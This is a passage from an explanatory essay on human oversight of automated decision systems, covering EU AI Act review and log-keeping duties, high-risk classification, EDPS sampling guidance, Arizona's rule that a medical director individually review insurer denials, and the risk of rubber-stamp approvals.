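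Neither article generally requires someone to review every case. Article 14 requires it for one use, identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. Since lawmakers wrote this rule for a single use, they probably did not intend Article 14 to require review of every case in other uses.

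It would be hard to call oversight effective if people see only flagged cases and so can't detect the cases the system misses. Random spot checks would help a deployer show that it monitors the system. The Act does not prescribe a sample size or an acceptable miss rate.

The table below applies both questions to several arrangements. The answers about involvement use the ICO's draft criteria, and those about oversight rest on an interpretation of the AI Act that no court has tested.

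| Arrangement | Was a person involved in the decision? | Do people effectively oversee the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads every case carefully | Yes | Probably, if someone also looks for patterns of error |
| Someone approves every case in two seconds | No | No |
| Flagged cases plus a random sample before release | Only for flagged and sampled cases | Possibly, if the sample is large enough and staff act on it |
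| Flagged cases plus a random sample a month later | Only for flagged cases | Possibly, but errors last longer |
| Nobody reads individual cases | No | Hard to show from totals alone |

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if those logs are under their control. Six months may be enough to investigate a fault in a recruitment tool, but it is too short for breast screening, where an interval cancer may appear nearly two years after the software helped to clear the scan. A screening programme should keep its logs at least until it has counted the interval cancers, as far as data protection law allows.

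### Which sorting systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and assessing visa applications. Article 6(3) exempts a system in these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that someone else makes. A provider could argue that sorting is only preparation, since an officer decides the flagged cases.

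This argument does not work for passed cases. If nobody examines a passed application, the sorting replaces an assessment rather than preparing for one. A tool that sorts incoming letters by language would have a much better claim to the exemption.

The exemption also never applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Scoring applicants on their suitability for a job almost certainly counts. Most systems that sort people in the areas listed in Annex III will therefore be high-risk, even if a person makes every final decision.

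The tax office in the example would probably fall outside these duties. Annex III doesn't list ordinary tax assessment, and according to the Act's introductory text, administrative work by tax authorities should not count as law enforcement. The GDPR would still apply, so taxpayers may have rights concerning an individual decision but no right under the AI Act to effective oversight of the system.

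Medical software can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not cover such products.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that installs a recruitment tool today has time to set up spot checks before Articles 14 and 26 take effect, but the GDPR's limits on automated decisions already apply.

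The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission missed the deadline. Such guidelines can help with borderline cases, but they do not bind the Court of Justice.

### What the EDPS asks organisations to show

The EDPS paper of September 2025 describes how to make human oversight work and explicitly offers no legal interpretation. It takes four conditions from earlier research: overseers must have a way to intervene, the information they need, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. An officer who can correct a decision only by missing a performance target may lack the last two.

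The paper accepts sampling where staff can't review every decision but points out two weaknesses. Checks come after the decision has taken effect, so harm may already have occurred, and people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It recommends that organisations use samples that represent different groups, check more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and publish information about how they sample.

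The criticism about timing is too broad, because an office that holds its decisions overnight can correct the sampled ones before they take effect. The concern about people outside the sample is harder to answer. A random sample can show roughly how many of them the system has failed, but not which ones.

In May 2026 the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions to assess themselves, though it is not a test of legal compliance. The checklist turns many of the paper's recommendations into things an organisation can document, including a limit on each overseer's workload, a record and analysis of every override, planted errors to test attention, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisals. The organisation should also test how its staff decide without the system's help, and reconsider its oversight whenever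 it updates the system.

The checklist requires a fixed sampling rate, "e.g., 10% of the total", covering both positive and negative outcomes. The ICO's audit toolkit lacks this requirement, so an organisation following it could draw its entire sample from flagged cases. In the 10,000-case example, a random 10% sample would include about 800 passed cases, enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate, but a much smaller office would need to sample a higher percentage.

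The checklist also refers to sampling decision logs, but a checker needs the original file as well, since a log can repeat the software's mistake.

### Individual review in Arizona

Some American laws require a person to review each case that has an unfavourable outcome. Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, has applied to health insurers since July 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

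An insurer can still approve claims automatically, since the duty applies to denials. This makes sense for protecting patients, who have little reason to object to an approval. But it does not protect the insurer or its other customers from paying for claims that a reviewer would have refused. Protecting them would require random checks of the approvals.

The duty could require a lot of work. Under the arrangement ProPublica described, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 25,000 hours, or about 74 doctors working full time for those two months. An insurer could hire more doctors, deny fewer claims or press its existing doctors to work faster. The law forbids relying solely on a recommendation but doesn't set a minimum time for each review.

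### Empty sign-offs and unseen individuals

Critics of case-by-case duties argue that such duties encourage people to sign off on cases without properly reviewing them. The tax office's 160 thorough spot checks take about 53 hours. If a new law required someone to approve all 8,000 passed returns and the office got no extra staff, the same 53 hours would allow 24 seconds per return. The office could then claim that an official had approved every assessment, although nobody would have had time to open the attached documents.

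There is evidence that this happens. One of the EDPS's examples is Robodebt, an Australian system that demanded repayments from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because managers set volume targets. In Poland, advisers could override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some managers discouraged or prohibited it.

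These failures show that individual review fails when managers reward speed or punish disagreement, not that it is useless. The same managers could ruin a spot check. Hurried approvals may also correct at least as many errors as a small sample does. On average, 160 thorough checks with an 80% catch rate find fewer than one of the 50 misses, while officials who glance at all 8,000 returns might notice several figures that look odd.

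The sample's advantage is that the office can learn from the errors it finds. A 24-second glance would not reveal the currency fault, because the fault shows up only in the pension statement. Thorough checks of 160 random returns have slightly less than an even chance of catching at least one of the 40 errors it caused. If the office then traces the cause and searches for similar returns, it can correct the other errors.

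The argument for the individual is that none of this helps someone with an undiscovered error in their case. The public can infer from a low miss rate that the system usually works, but a person whose refund is wrong still loses money. The ICO makes a related point in its draft, warning that what is true of most people may not be true of a particular person. The system may be more likely to misjudge someone with unusual circumstances, and a small random sample may include no similar case to reveal the error.

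The right to ask for human intervention only partly closes this gap because, like an appeal, it helps only people who suspect an error and pursue it.

Individual review is therefore easiest to justify for refusals and other outcomes that could seriously harm someone, especially when a correction would come too late. For routine approvals, staff may do more good by reviewing a well-designed sample. But even where the law requires individual review, regulators need statistics to enforce it. A regulator in Arizona could ask an insurer for its review times and for the results of seeded cases in which the recommended denial was wrong. If the insurer's doctors signed most of those denials, they would be providing the required signatures without the independent judgement that the law demands.
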